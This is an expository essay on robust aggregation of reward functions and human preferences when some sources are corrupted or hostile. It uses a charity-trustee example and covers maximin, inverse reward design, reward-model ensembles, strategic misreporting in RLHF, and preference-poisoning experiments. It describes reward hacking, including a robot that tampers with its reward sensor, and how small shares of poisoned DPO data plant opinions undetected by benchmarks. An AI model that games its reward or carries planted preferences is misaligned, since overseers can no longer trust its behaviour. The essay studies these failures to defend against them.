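| Option | P1 and P2 | The other three | Total | Median | Trimmed average |
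|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |

A has the higher total, but B has the higher median, and would even if the harm to P1 and P2 were a thousand times worse. Nothing in the scores distinguishes P1 and P2 from two corrupted trustees who want to block B. Szabo and colleagues accept that the median may seem to have a serious drawback, because once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the result, however high the stakes are on those theories. They suspect that the best compromise is to trim a moderate share.

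In this example, trimming one score at each end gives the right answer, because it can drop only one of P1's and P2's objections. Tournesol's 20% quantile would also favour A, though it would let two hostile trustees block B just as easily. If only P1 objected, trimming would remove the objection, and B would win however badly it harmed the people P1 represents.

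## Acting on the worst case among several reward functions

Maximin scores each option by the lowest score any component gives it, then picks the option with the highest result. This means one person's serious objection always counts, even when it would have no effect on a median or trimmed average. If B would badly harm the people P1 represents, and P1 therefore scores it 0, then B's overall score is 0 and maximin picks A.

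*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) presents maximin as a game in which one player designs a society and an opponent then decides which of its members the designer will become. The opponent always picks the worst-off member, so the designer does best by making that member as well off as possible. Abraham Wald proposed the principle for decisions under uncertainty, and the philosopher John Rawls applied it to justice. Engineers use it when they have several candidate reward functions and don't know which one is right.

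### A veto for every component

Without Q, the lowest scores are 6 for A, 8 for B and 0 for X, so maximin picks B. But suppose every trustee's scores are put on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q reports 0 for A and B and 1 for X. The honest trustees give X a 0, so all three options tie with a lowest score of 0, and maximin can't choose among them.

A lottery can break the tie. If it picks A, B and X with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $x$, then P1 and P2 expect $a + 0.8b$, P3 and P4 expect $0.6a + b$, and Q expects $x$. The lowest of these three values is largest when they are all equal, which requires $b = 2a$ and $x = 2.6a$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A gets 18%, B gets 36% and X gets 46%. On their original scale, the honest trustees expect about 18.6 points instead of 36. Nash bargaining would give X only 20%, which is Q's weight.

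This calculation doesn't use weights, so Q would get the same 46% with one seat out of a hundred, if the other 99 trustees were divided between the two honest views.

The scale matters too, but Q now gains by understating his utilities. If the honest trustees keep their original scores of up to 10 and Q reports only 1 for X, the best lottery gives X about 90%, because Q's expected score reaches the others' level only when X is very likely. If the rule accepts negative numbers, Q can win without a lottery by reporting −1 for A and B and 0 for X. X then wins outright because its lowest score is 0, while A and B each have a lowest score of −1. The breakdown point is then 1/5, or zero when measured by weight.

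Maximin makes sense when the components are rival guesses about the same truth, because a low score is then evidence that an option may be terrible. But Q gives B a 0 because the charity would survive under it. Maximin handles that 0 as if it were the same kind of evidence, so it protects Q from disappointment as much as it protects the honest trustees from ruin.

Cousins notes Robert Nozick's criticism that Rawls's theory is too averse to risk, and derives milder rules by weakening the opponent. The opponent sets the probability of becoming each member, within limits, instead of choosing one member. This is maximin if there are no limits, and a weighted sum if the limits allow only one set of probabilities. If the opponent can put at most a third of the probability on any one trustee, the best lottery gives A one third, B two thirds and X nothing. But two corrupted trustees could together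 receive two thirds of the probability, which would raise X's chance to about half.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Much of the engineering work on worst-case planning deals with honest mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only those kinds of terrain. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

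Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the list of weights she wrote for the features of the environment and $w^*$ is the list she really wants, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi).$$

$\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each feature the robot would encounter if it followed $\tilde w$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, a probability distribution over what she might really want. Because the training maps had no lava, a true reward that heavily penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it, so both remain plausible.

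The robot then samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route whose lowest score under any of them is highest. Maximising the average reward would defeat the purpose, because it amounts to planning with a single, averaged reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that used the posterior avoided lava reliably when it could identify each kind of terrain. In another test, two sensors had always given matching readings during training but gave conflicting readings for a new kind of square. The cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors identified.

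In a harder version of the experiment, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The method still worked well if the designer fitted her reward to those raw numbers. It did worse if she used a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mislabel lava as a target.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also depends on the designer's good intentions. If Q wrote the reward and tested it on cases where it led to ruin, the robot would infer that its designer wanted ruin.

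### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Like the median, the worst case depends on where each component's zero is set. Suppose a robot has two actions and scores both relative to the second, which therefore scores 0 under every possible reward function. The robot will take the second action unless the first is better under all of them. If it scored both relative to the first action instead, it would favour the first.

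Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average features from training, and a measure of how much reward the available routes offer overall. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

The charity could measure everything relative to running no new programme, which each honest trustee values at 5. B is then a gain of 3 for P1 and P2 and of 5 for P3 and P4, while X is a loss of 5 for all four. If Q claims that both A and B would make him worse off, running no new programme is the only option under which no trustee reports a loss. Q can therefore stop both good programmes, but he can't get X chosen.

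He can also exploit lotteries. If he claims to be indifferent between A, B and doing nothing, and to gain only 0.01 from X, the best lottery gives X a 42% chance and leaves each honest trustee with barely more than 5 points.

### When two learned rewards conflict

Several written rewards can be better evidence of the designer's goal than one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each of several environments, and combined the rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. In studies with grid maps and a robot arm, people took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments. The resulting plans also had 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) in new environments. Multiplication suits this task because every reward comes from someone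 trying to express the same goal.

Multiplying the likelihoods from each source fails when confident sources contradict each other. Suppose Alice asks for avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Her words have a likelihood of 0.95 if she really wants toast, 0.001 if she wants cake and 0.05 if she wants pasta. Her behaviour has a likelihood of 0.001 if she wants toast, 0.95 if she wants cake and 0.05 if she wants pasta. The products are 0.00095 for toast, 0.00095 for cake and 0.0025 for pasta. If the three were equally likely to begin with, pasta now has a probability of 57%, though neither source supports it.

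Krasheninnikov and colleagues look for a distribution over reward functions that keeps the disagreement open until the agent can learn more. They list four properties it should have:

- It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If one source says Alice wants the shortest flight and the other says the cheapest, she may want one that costs $2 and takes 5 hours, instead of one at $9 for 1 hour or $1 for 9 hours.
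- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two sources favour should come up about equally often.

The algorithm Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) compares two reward functions through the behaviour they produce. It draws a random fraction $b$ and simulates a set of action sequences, with a fraction $b$ of them from an agent that follows the first reward function and the rest from an agent that follows the second. It then finds the reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one agent had produced it. Repeating these steps gives a distribution of reward functions.

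A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for every mixture of the two sources' feature weights. With $n$ features there can be up to $2^n$ mixtures.

| Method | Includes every mixture of feature weights | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Follows the sources where they agree | Balances the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | No | If they agree on all behaviour | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
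| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | If all the mixtures agree too | Yes |

No method in their comparison fully had all four properties. A test in a simulated kitchen shows why. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any step. One source gives cake 3 points and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. If both 3s are mistakes, pasta is best. MIRD-IF allows for this possibility, so the robot leaves the flour alone. Under MIRD the robot makes dough, because either source alone would lead it to do so. Which behaviour is right depends on how much one trusts the sources when they agree.

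In these tests, the robot avoided actions that would reduce its ability to satisfy any of the plausible rewards later. When one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7, a robot that added the rewards always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor the source with the larger number, though the robot sometimes did nothing when using them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only this small kitchen, with five runs per setting, and expect the method to require a lot of computation in realistic environments.

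"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" proves that following any reward function MIRD produces does at least as well, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two inputs. This guarantee helps little if the worse input is Q's. Q would gain little by exaggerating, because MIRD works from behaviour, but he would still have half the influence because MIRD weights the two inputs equally. An agent that drew a reward function from MIRD's distribution and followed it would choose X half the time. A cautious agent would wait and ask, which is safe only if the delay doesn't harm the charity and the person who answers is honest.

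### When many sources can check one another

When two sources disagree about the reward, a majority vote cannot settle which is right. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows when additional sources solve this problem. In its model, each state of the world has a true reward, but the agent may observe a false one. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a house robot's sensor so that the robot observes the maximum reward.

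If rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every world, there is another with true rewards of $1 - r$ instead of $r$ and corruption that makes the observations identical. The agent behaves the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with many good states and at most two corrupt ones, in which an agent that knows about the corruption and reasons by Bayes' rule still does almost as badly as possible. An ordinary learning agent observes a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it has no other observations that could show a corrupt state's high reward to be false.

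The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for instance from stories or from a supervisor's choices. Suppose at most $q$ states give corrupt observations. The agent can then learn every true reward if it observes each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, at most $q$ observations are wrong and all the others agree, so the majority is right.

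With $q = 1$, this means three observers. Two are enough if they agree, because a false report would require both to be corrupt. If they disagree, as Alice's words and behaviour do, the agent needs a third.

A majority can settle the matter only if honest sources report the same thing. If the trustees' scores were five readings of one true reward, the four zeros for X would show that Q's report was false, but they would not settle the choice between A and B, on which the honest trustees differ. The value of $q$ also has to be realistic, because three sources that share a flaw can outvote two good ones.

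### Dropping unlikely hypotheses first

A pessimistic agent can limit the number of vetoes by ignoring hypotheses it considers very unlikely. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict both what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. If every plan has a worst case of zero, it asks a mentor, such as a human, to choose. It may also ask when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

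Over time, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It also probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. For an event $E$, the probability that it respects this limit throughout its life is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial weight of the true model. The proof uses a second model, with initial weight $c_E w(\mu)$, that makes the same predictions as the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence from before $E$ therefore cannot separate the two models. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the second model and gives any plan that causes $E$ a worst case of zero.

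Keeping such warnings makes it harder to exclude a planted hypothesis. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.1 and the warning model with a hundredth of that. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of failure, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999. The agent then has to keep every hypothesis with a weight of 0.00001 or more, including Q's. A lower $\beta$ would remove Q's hypothesis but could remove the warning too. (Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of watching the mentor first can greatly increase the weight of the true model.)

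Once Q's hypothesis is in the set, its weight no longer matters. If the hypothesis predicts zero reward for A and B, both have a worst case of zero. If all the other models predict even a little reward for X, X has the best worst case and the agent may choose it. If the set includes a model that predicts zero reward for X, every option scores zero and the agent asks its mentor, so Q only causes a delay.

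Evidence can eventually remove Q's hypothesis. If the mentor chooses B and the agent receives a reward, the prediction of zero was wrong. A bare reward function is harder to remove, because it only specifies what is valuable and predicts nothing that an observation could refute.

Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm, because the calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models. They also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

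### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models use a more practical version of the same idea. They train several reward models, which are neural networks that predict human judgements, and combine their scores. Using several models addresses a common failure of training on one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that used a large reward model in place of human judgement. As researchers optimised against a smaller reward model, the large model's scores first rose and then fell.

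According to *UMM-RM* (2025), Coste and colleagues (2024) studied three ways to combine the reward models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and adjusting the score for uncertainty when the models disagree. Some ensembles save compute by having their members share most of a network. *UMM-RM* reports that ensembles whose members each have their own LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) resist reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differ only in their final layer.

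*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging brings an ensemble closer to the true reward. It also shows that if a reward model is close to the true reward on the original language model's answers, the gains from training on it carry over. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. If each of $n$ models has an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

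$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.3, five models reduce the variance to 44% of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 30%.

In experiments reported in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ensembles are more robust when their members already differ at the start of pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even members that differ from the start share some failures, so reward hacking remains possible. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also says that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. It instead applies pessimism to a single reward model when choosing the best of several candidate answers.

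Others restrict which rewards the worst case can include. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the worst reward function among those that correlate with the one its designers wrote. Across several environments, this gave better worst-case performance and more stable results than ORPO, an earlier method. Such a restriction could exclude Q's plain demand for X because it runs opposite to the honest scores. He would then have to plant a reward function that agrees with the others on most outcomes and differs where it matters to him.

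If Q controls one of five reward models and all scores must lie between 0 and 1, averaging lets him change only whether A or B wins. Taking the lowest score gives him a veto. A penalty for disagreement can be even worse. Suppose the rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from each option's average, and Q gives every option 0. B has an average of 0.72 and a variance of 0.138. If the multiple is 6, B scores about −0.11 and A about −0.17. X wins with 0, because all five models give it 0 and it therefore has no variance to penalize.

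## Reward models learned from people who misreport

In RLHF, Q is more likely to be one of many annotators training a single reward model than to control a whole model himself. He never states a utility function, and only picks the better of two responses, repeatedly. This prevents him from exaggerating how strongly he prefers a response in any one comparison, but he can still lie about which one he prefers. The effect of those lies depends on how training turns the annotators' choices into rewards.

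### How comparisons become one reward

The usual method, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain for statisticians, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that each response $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$, and that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the person picks each response half the time. If $y$'s reward is higher by 1, they pick $y$ 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Developers usually build the reward function from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number.

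Only differences between rewards affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for any utility function. The unit is fixed, because a gap of 1 always means choosing the higher-reward response 73% of the time. The model therefore has a common scale, on which consistent choices count as strong preferences and wavering ones as weak. This scale is a convention, since someone who wavers may care a great deal but find the question hard.

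The method was designed to estimate one reward from noisy answers. When annotators want different things, pooling their answers turns the method into an aggregation rule. If they compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by how many comparisons each one won. If they also always pick the option they prefer, this is the Borda count ranking. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit this observation to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), and note that aggregating answers this way gives annotators a reason to misreport.

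### One trustee's false answers

Suppose each of the charity's trustees makes 100 comparisons between descriptions of A and B, and 2 points on their original scale equal one unit of reward. P1 and P2 value A 2 points above B, so each chooses A about 73 times. P3 and P4 value A 4 points below B, so each chooses A about 12 times. Suppose Q sincerely values A 1 point above B.

| Annotator | Times A is chosen if Q is truthful | Times A is chosen if Q always picks A |
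|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 73 each | 73 each |
| P3 and P4 | 12 each | 12 each |
| Q | 62 | 100 |
| Total out of 500 | 232 | 270 |

With only two options, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the ratio of their wins. If Q is truthful, B leads by $\log(268/232) \approx 0.14$, which is the right result even if Q's own point counts. If he always picks A, A leads by $\log(270/230) \approx 0.16$. Q never claims to prefer the option he likes less, but he hides his hesitation, and the model fits his answers as a strong preference.

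Q cannot force X this way. If all five trustees compare every pair equally often, X wins little more than a fifth of its comparisons, even if Q always chooses it. Two corrupted trustees also cannot force X, but three can, so the breakdown point is 3/5, the same as for scores between 0 and 10. This result depends on the trustees answering equal numbers of comparisons. If Q answers more than four times as many as each of the others, his answers outnumber all of theirs combined. If he can choose which responses people compare, the six variants of X that defeated Borda scoring will work here too.

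### When the reward depends on shared features

A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it relies on features that many responses share. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a simplified version in which a labeler's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features. They examine recent methods that estimate each labeler's weights and then combine them, and prove that labelers can manipulate these methods.

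Their first example has two labelers and two features. The first labeler cares only about the first feature, and the second labeler cares only about the second feature. Response $a$ has half a unit of each feature, and response $b$ has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With truthful reports, $a$ has a total utility of 1 and $b$ has 0.75, so $a$ wins. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as he likes the first, the total for $a$ drops to 0.5 and the total for $b$ stays at 0.75. Response $b$ then wins, and the first labeler's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler, in a version of the example where the second labeler cares equally about both features.

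A second example shows how much damage one labeler can do. Suppose four honest labelers give accuracy a weight of 1, and a fifth gives a weight of 1 to mentions of his product. Nobody cares about semicolons. The rule accepts weights of up to 4. Response $a$ scores 0.99 for accuracy and nothing else. Response $b$ scores 0.1 for product mentions, 0.995 for semicolons and 0 for accuracy. If the fifth labeler claims to give semicolons a weight of 4, $b$ wins by 3.98 to 3.96. The labelers' true total falls from 3.96 to 0.1, all of which goes to him. (The features and numbers here are illustrative, but the structure is that of the proof.)

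The proof works only if the limit on weights is much looser than the honest labelers require. If the limit had been 1, the semicolons could have added only 0.995 to $b$. A cap of 100 on trustees who never score above 10 has the same problem, but a tight limit is harder to set here if the designer doesn't know how strongly people feel about hundreds of features.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method that never rewards lying must sometimes achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, where $k$ is the number of labelers.

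The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem by making each candidate a response with its own feature. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two responses. Suppose it follows one labeler out of five. He gets 1 point from his favourite response and almost 1 from his second choice. The other four each get 1 point from his second choice and almost nothing from his favourite. The method picks his favourite, worth about 1 point in total, when his second choice is worth about 5.

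Choosing the labeler at random doesn't help in the worst case. If the five labelers have different favourites but the same second choice, every draw gives about 1 point in total, while the shared second choice would give about 5. The charity example is far from these worst cases, since drawing a trustee at random gave the four honest trustees an average of 27.2 points out of a possible 36.

### A median of reward models

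To get a better guarantee, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeler's own comparisons.
2. Around each fit, mark out the region of weights that the labeler's answers don't rule out.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, and repeat this for every way of picking one point from each labeler's region.
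4. Choose the policy whose lowest score under any of these medians is highest.

The key assumption is that the system can set every feature independently. The best policy then turns a feature fully up if its median weight is positive and fully down if it is negative, so only the median's sign matters. A labeler who wants more of some feature already gets it if the median is positive. If the median is negative despite his honest report, a larger positive report won't change its sign. He therefore has no reason to lie, and each feature is in effect decided by majority vote.

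This would be exact if the system could see everyone's weights. It has to estimate them, and estimation errors can flip a sign, which leaves some room for gain. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the gain from misreporting. The factor $\kappa$ is large when a labeler's comparisons provide little information about some of the policies the system could end up with. Most guarantees in this field require good data only about the best policy, but a labeler who lies can push the system toward a different one. Labelers cannot change $\kappa$ because it depends on which comparisons they receive, not on their answers.

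The average utility lost through using the algorithm is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks with more labelers. The second comes from estimation and grows with them. To keep it constant while doubling the number of labelers, each one has to answer four times as many comparisons, which makes eight times as many in all.

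Being able to set every feature independently is a strong requirement. A summary cannot be both as short and as detailed as possible, and the charity has only three options, so it cannot freely mix their good and bad points. The weighted-sum model of rewards is also a simplification.

The first term also depends on an unstated condition. The 2025 version of the proof assumes that the median approaches the average for any distribution of labelers without heavy tails, but this is true only of symmetric distributions, not lopsided ones. If 70% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it +5, the average is 0.8 but the median is −1 no matter how many labelers there are, so the algorithm will reduce the feature when it should increase it.

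### A limit in which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers without recording who gave them, approaches a strategyproof rule as annotators become more decisive.

They also assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features. They describe a deployed model by its impact, a list of numbers showing how far its choices shift each feature on average, compared with random choices. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of those numbers. At the best fit, the model's choices have the same impact as the recorded answers. So if people later ask the same mix of questions that the annotators saw, the model gives everyone the same expected welfare as a much simpler system that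 draws an annotator at random for each question and answers as that annotator would.

Suppose the annotators always choose the response they prefer. If they all answer the same share of each kind of question, the simpler system is random dictatorship, which is strategyproof. A single trained model that answers with the right probabilities can replace the lottery, because it has the same effect in expectation (or very nearly the same in some boundary cases).

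Annotators can again gain by lying if their answers sometimes vary. In the charity's comparisons, Q's truthful answers led to a model that chose A 46.4% of the time, and his exaggeration raised this to 54%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator always gains by stating his preferences more strongly, so he has no best report. But he gains less when his honest answers are already firm. If Q would truthfully pick A 99 times out of 100, exaggeration could raise A's share by only 0.2 percentage points. In general, the distance from random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive.

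This explains why the two papers agree. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, labelers choose with Bradley–Terry noise, so they can misstate how strongly they feel as well as what they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the noise disappear, so labelers can misstate only what they prefer. The systems also differ, because the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues attack pick whatever maximises the estimated total or minimum utility, while the pooled model mixes its answers in proportion to the annotators' choices. If a developer had the pooled model always give the response with the highest fitted reward out of three or more, the result would again be the Borda count, and annotators could gain by misreporting.

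The lower bound also applies to the limit, since random dictatorship does badly in exactly the cases the bound describes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss is unlimited when they measure welfare against choosing at random. Suppose one user in ten gains 10 points from response $b$, and the other nine gain 1 point each from response $a$. Response $b$ is better by a point in total, but the model returns $a$ 90% of the time, so it does worse than a fair coin. In the charity example, X again has a 20% chance against either programme in the limit.

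They also computed the outcomes of several rules from people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because these data did not pit minorities with strong preferences against majorities with weak ones. Some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot responses still ended up worse off than under random answers. A rule that guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare prevents this by giving extra weight to anyone who would fall below the minimum, though it somewhat lowers average welfare. Nobody in these data was trying to exploit the rules, but Q could gain the extra weight by claiming that B would harm him.

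### When only some of the comparisons are bad

Other researchers assume nothing about what the corrupted annotators want and only limit how much they can corrupt. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), by Mandal and colleagues, supposes that an adversary has altered a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, by reversing the answers or by changing the record of what people compared. Its method learns a reward model and a set of plausible alternatives, then chooses a policy that does well under the worst of them. The paper describes its guarantees as the first for this problem. They depend on how well the data cover the relevant behaviour, because a few false answers do more harm where there are few honest ones.

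A different defence is to look for the bad comparisons and reduce their influence. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One version removes the $K$ comparisons that most affect training, and another gives them less weight. Like a trimmed average, this defence can also remove honest reports, such as the only comparison on an important question.

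Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider $M$ sources that are all slightly wrong about one true objective. In each of $K$ rounds, every source compares the system's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. A source's error in a round is the difference between its probability of preferring the system's behaviour and the correct probability. Over all the rounds, no source's errors may add up to more than $\omega$. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where such errors could do the most damage, and its total regret grows roughly as

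$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Treating all the labels as accurate can lead to far higher regret, up to about $\omega\sqrt{K}$ or $K$, whichever is smaller.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, four sources and an $\omega$ of 10, which allows each source to be wrong by 50 percentage points in 20 rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm's regret is about 50 + 10 = 60, compared with up to 1,000 for naive pooling. With 100 sources, the first term drops to 10. Adding more sources of the same quality then helps little, because the remaining regret comes from errors that the sources may share.

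This guarantee works better for careless annotators than for hostile ones. The limit $\omega$ applies to every source, so a single source that lies in every round pushes $\omega$ towards $K$, and the guarantee becomes vacuous even if all the other sources are perfect. The theory also assumes one correct objective, so it would count the honest disagreement between P1 and P3 as error.

### Experiments with poisoned preferences

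Several experiments have tested the effects of planting false comparisons in the training data, which researchers call poisoning. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons used for DPO favoured responses with a planted opinion. The two language models tested learned to prefer the planted response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. The opinion also appeared more often in their answers to new prompts, but this effect was limited. Their scores on an ordinary benchmark still improved, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

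*DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a stronger effect on a small model that answers questions about images. With 8% of the preference data poisoned, the model gave the planted answer in 66.5% of targeted cases on one task and 79.8% on another. Its accuracy on ordinary cases was 97.8% on the first task and 86.0% on the second. The effect persisted through five training passes over the data.

Theoretical work is more reassuring. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025), which found that an attacker who adds false comparisons to an honest dataset may need a great many of them to mislead the training. The two findings may be compatible. An attacker who wants to change what a model does everywhere has to outweigh the honest comparisons as a whole, as three corrupted trustees out of five can, but one who targets a narrow set of cases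 has to outweigh only the comparisons that bear on those cases, and there may be hardly any. A video that only an attacker has rated is vulnerable for the same reason. If this explanation is right, the overall share of corrupted data is a poor measure of safety, since 8% of the total can be nearly all the evidence on one subject.

### Paying people to tell the truth

Robust training is designed to work even when some answers are false. Another approach uses payments to discourage false answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several such proposals, including *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024). Many of them extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which people pay for the loss their report causes everyone else.

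Suppose the trustees add up uncapped scores, and points convert to money at a fixed price. If Q's report changes the choice from B to A, he pays for the 4 points that the others lose. If he forces X, he pays for 36 points. Changing the choice to A is worthwhile for him only if he really values A over B by more than 4 points, and in that case A is the right choice once his interests count.

Payments thus deter a liar with ordinary interests, but a hostile one with enough money may be willing to pay 36 points to ruin the charity. Two attackers can ruin it without paying. If each reports 40 for X, X wins even without one of their reports, because three honest trustees give B at most 28 in total. Neither report changes the outcome on its own, so neither attacker pays. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

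### Making people live with what they demonstrate

Some systems learn from what people do instead of what they say. In an assistance game, a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it must infer from their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people with different goals. Each person first demonstrates a way of doing a task, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities.

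People can exaggerate with actions too. Suppose a robot gardener copies the average share of time that two people spend on vegetables. Alice wants 60% and Bob wants 20%, so honest demonstrations lead to 40%. If Alice grows only vegetables while the robot is watching, the average rises to the 60% she wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for a common family of learning methods, a person can quickly compute the most effective misleading demonstration, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent manipulation. Results by Gibbard also imply that no acceptable method is always strategyproof here.

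They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and a group of pranksters trained it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours by sending it a great many extreme messages. They faced no penalty for doing so.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to learn from work whose results people have to live with. If Alice has to eat what she grows, she loses something by planting only vegetables. Let $\beta$ be the importance of a person's own results relative to what the robot does later. In a single choice where utilities are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, a person loses at least $\beta$ by giving a false demonstration and can gain at most $M$ from the robot's response, so lying never benefits them when $\beta$ is greater than $M$. Smaller positive values of $\beta$ still help. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that when three people vote on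 three options and the option with the most first choices wins, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from 1/3 when $\beta$ is 0 to 1/9 when it is 1.

Paid annotators who compare chatbot responses are close to the case where $\beta$ is 0, because the responses they choose rarely affect them. Developers could give people a reason to choose well by asking them to rate answers to questions they need answered. That would restrain someone who exaggerates, but Q would work for X even if he behaved honestly, and a robot that learned this correctly would add his wish for ruin to the sum.
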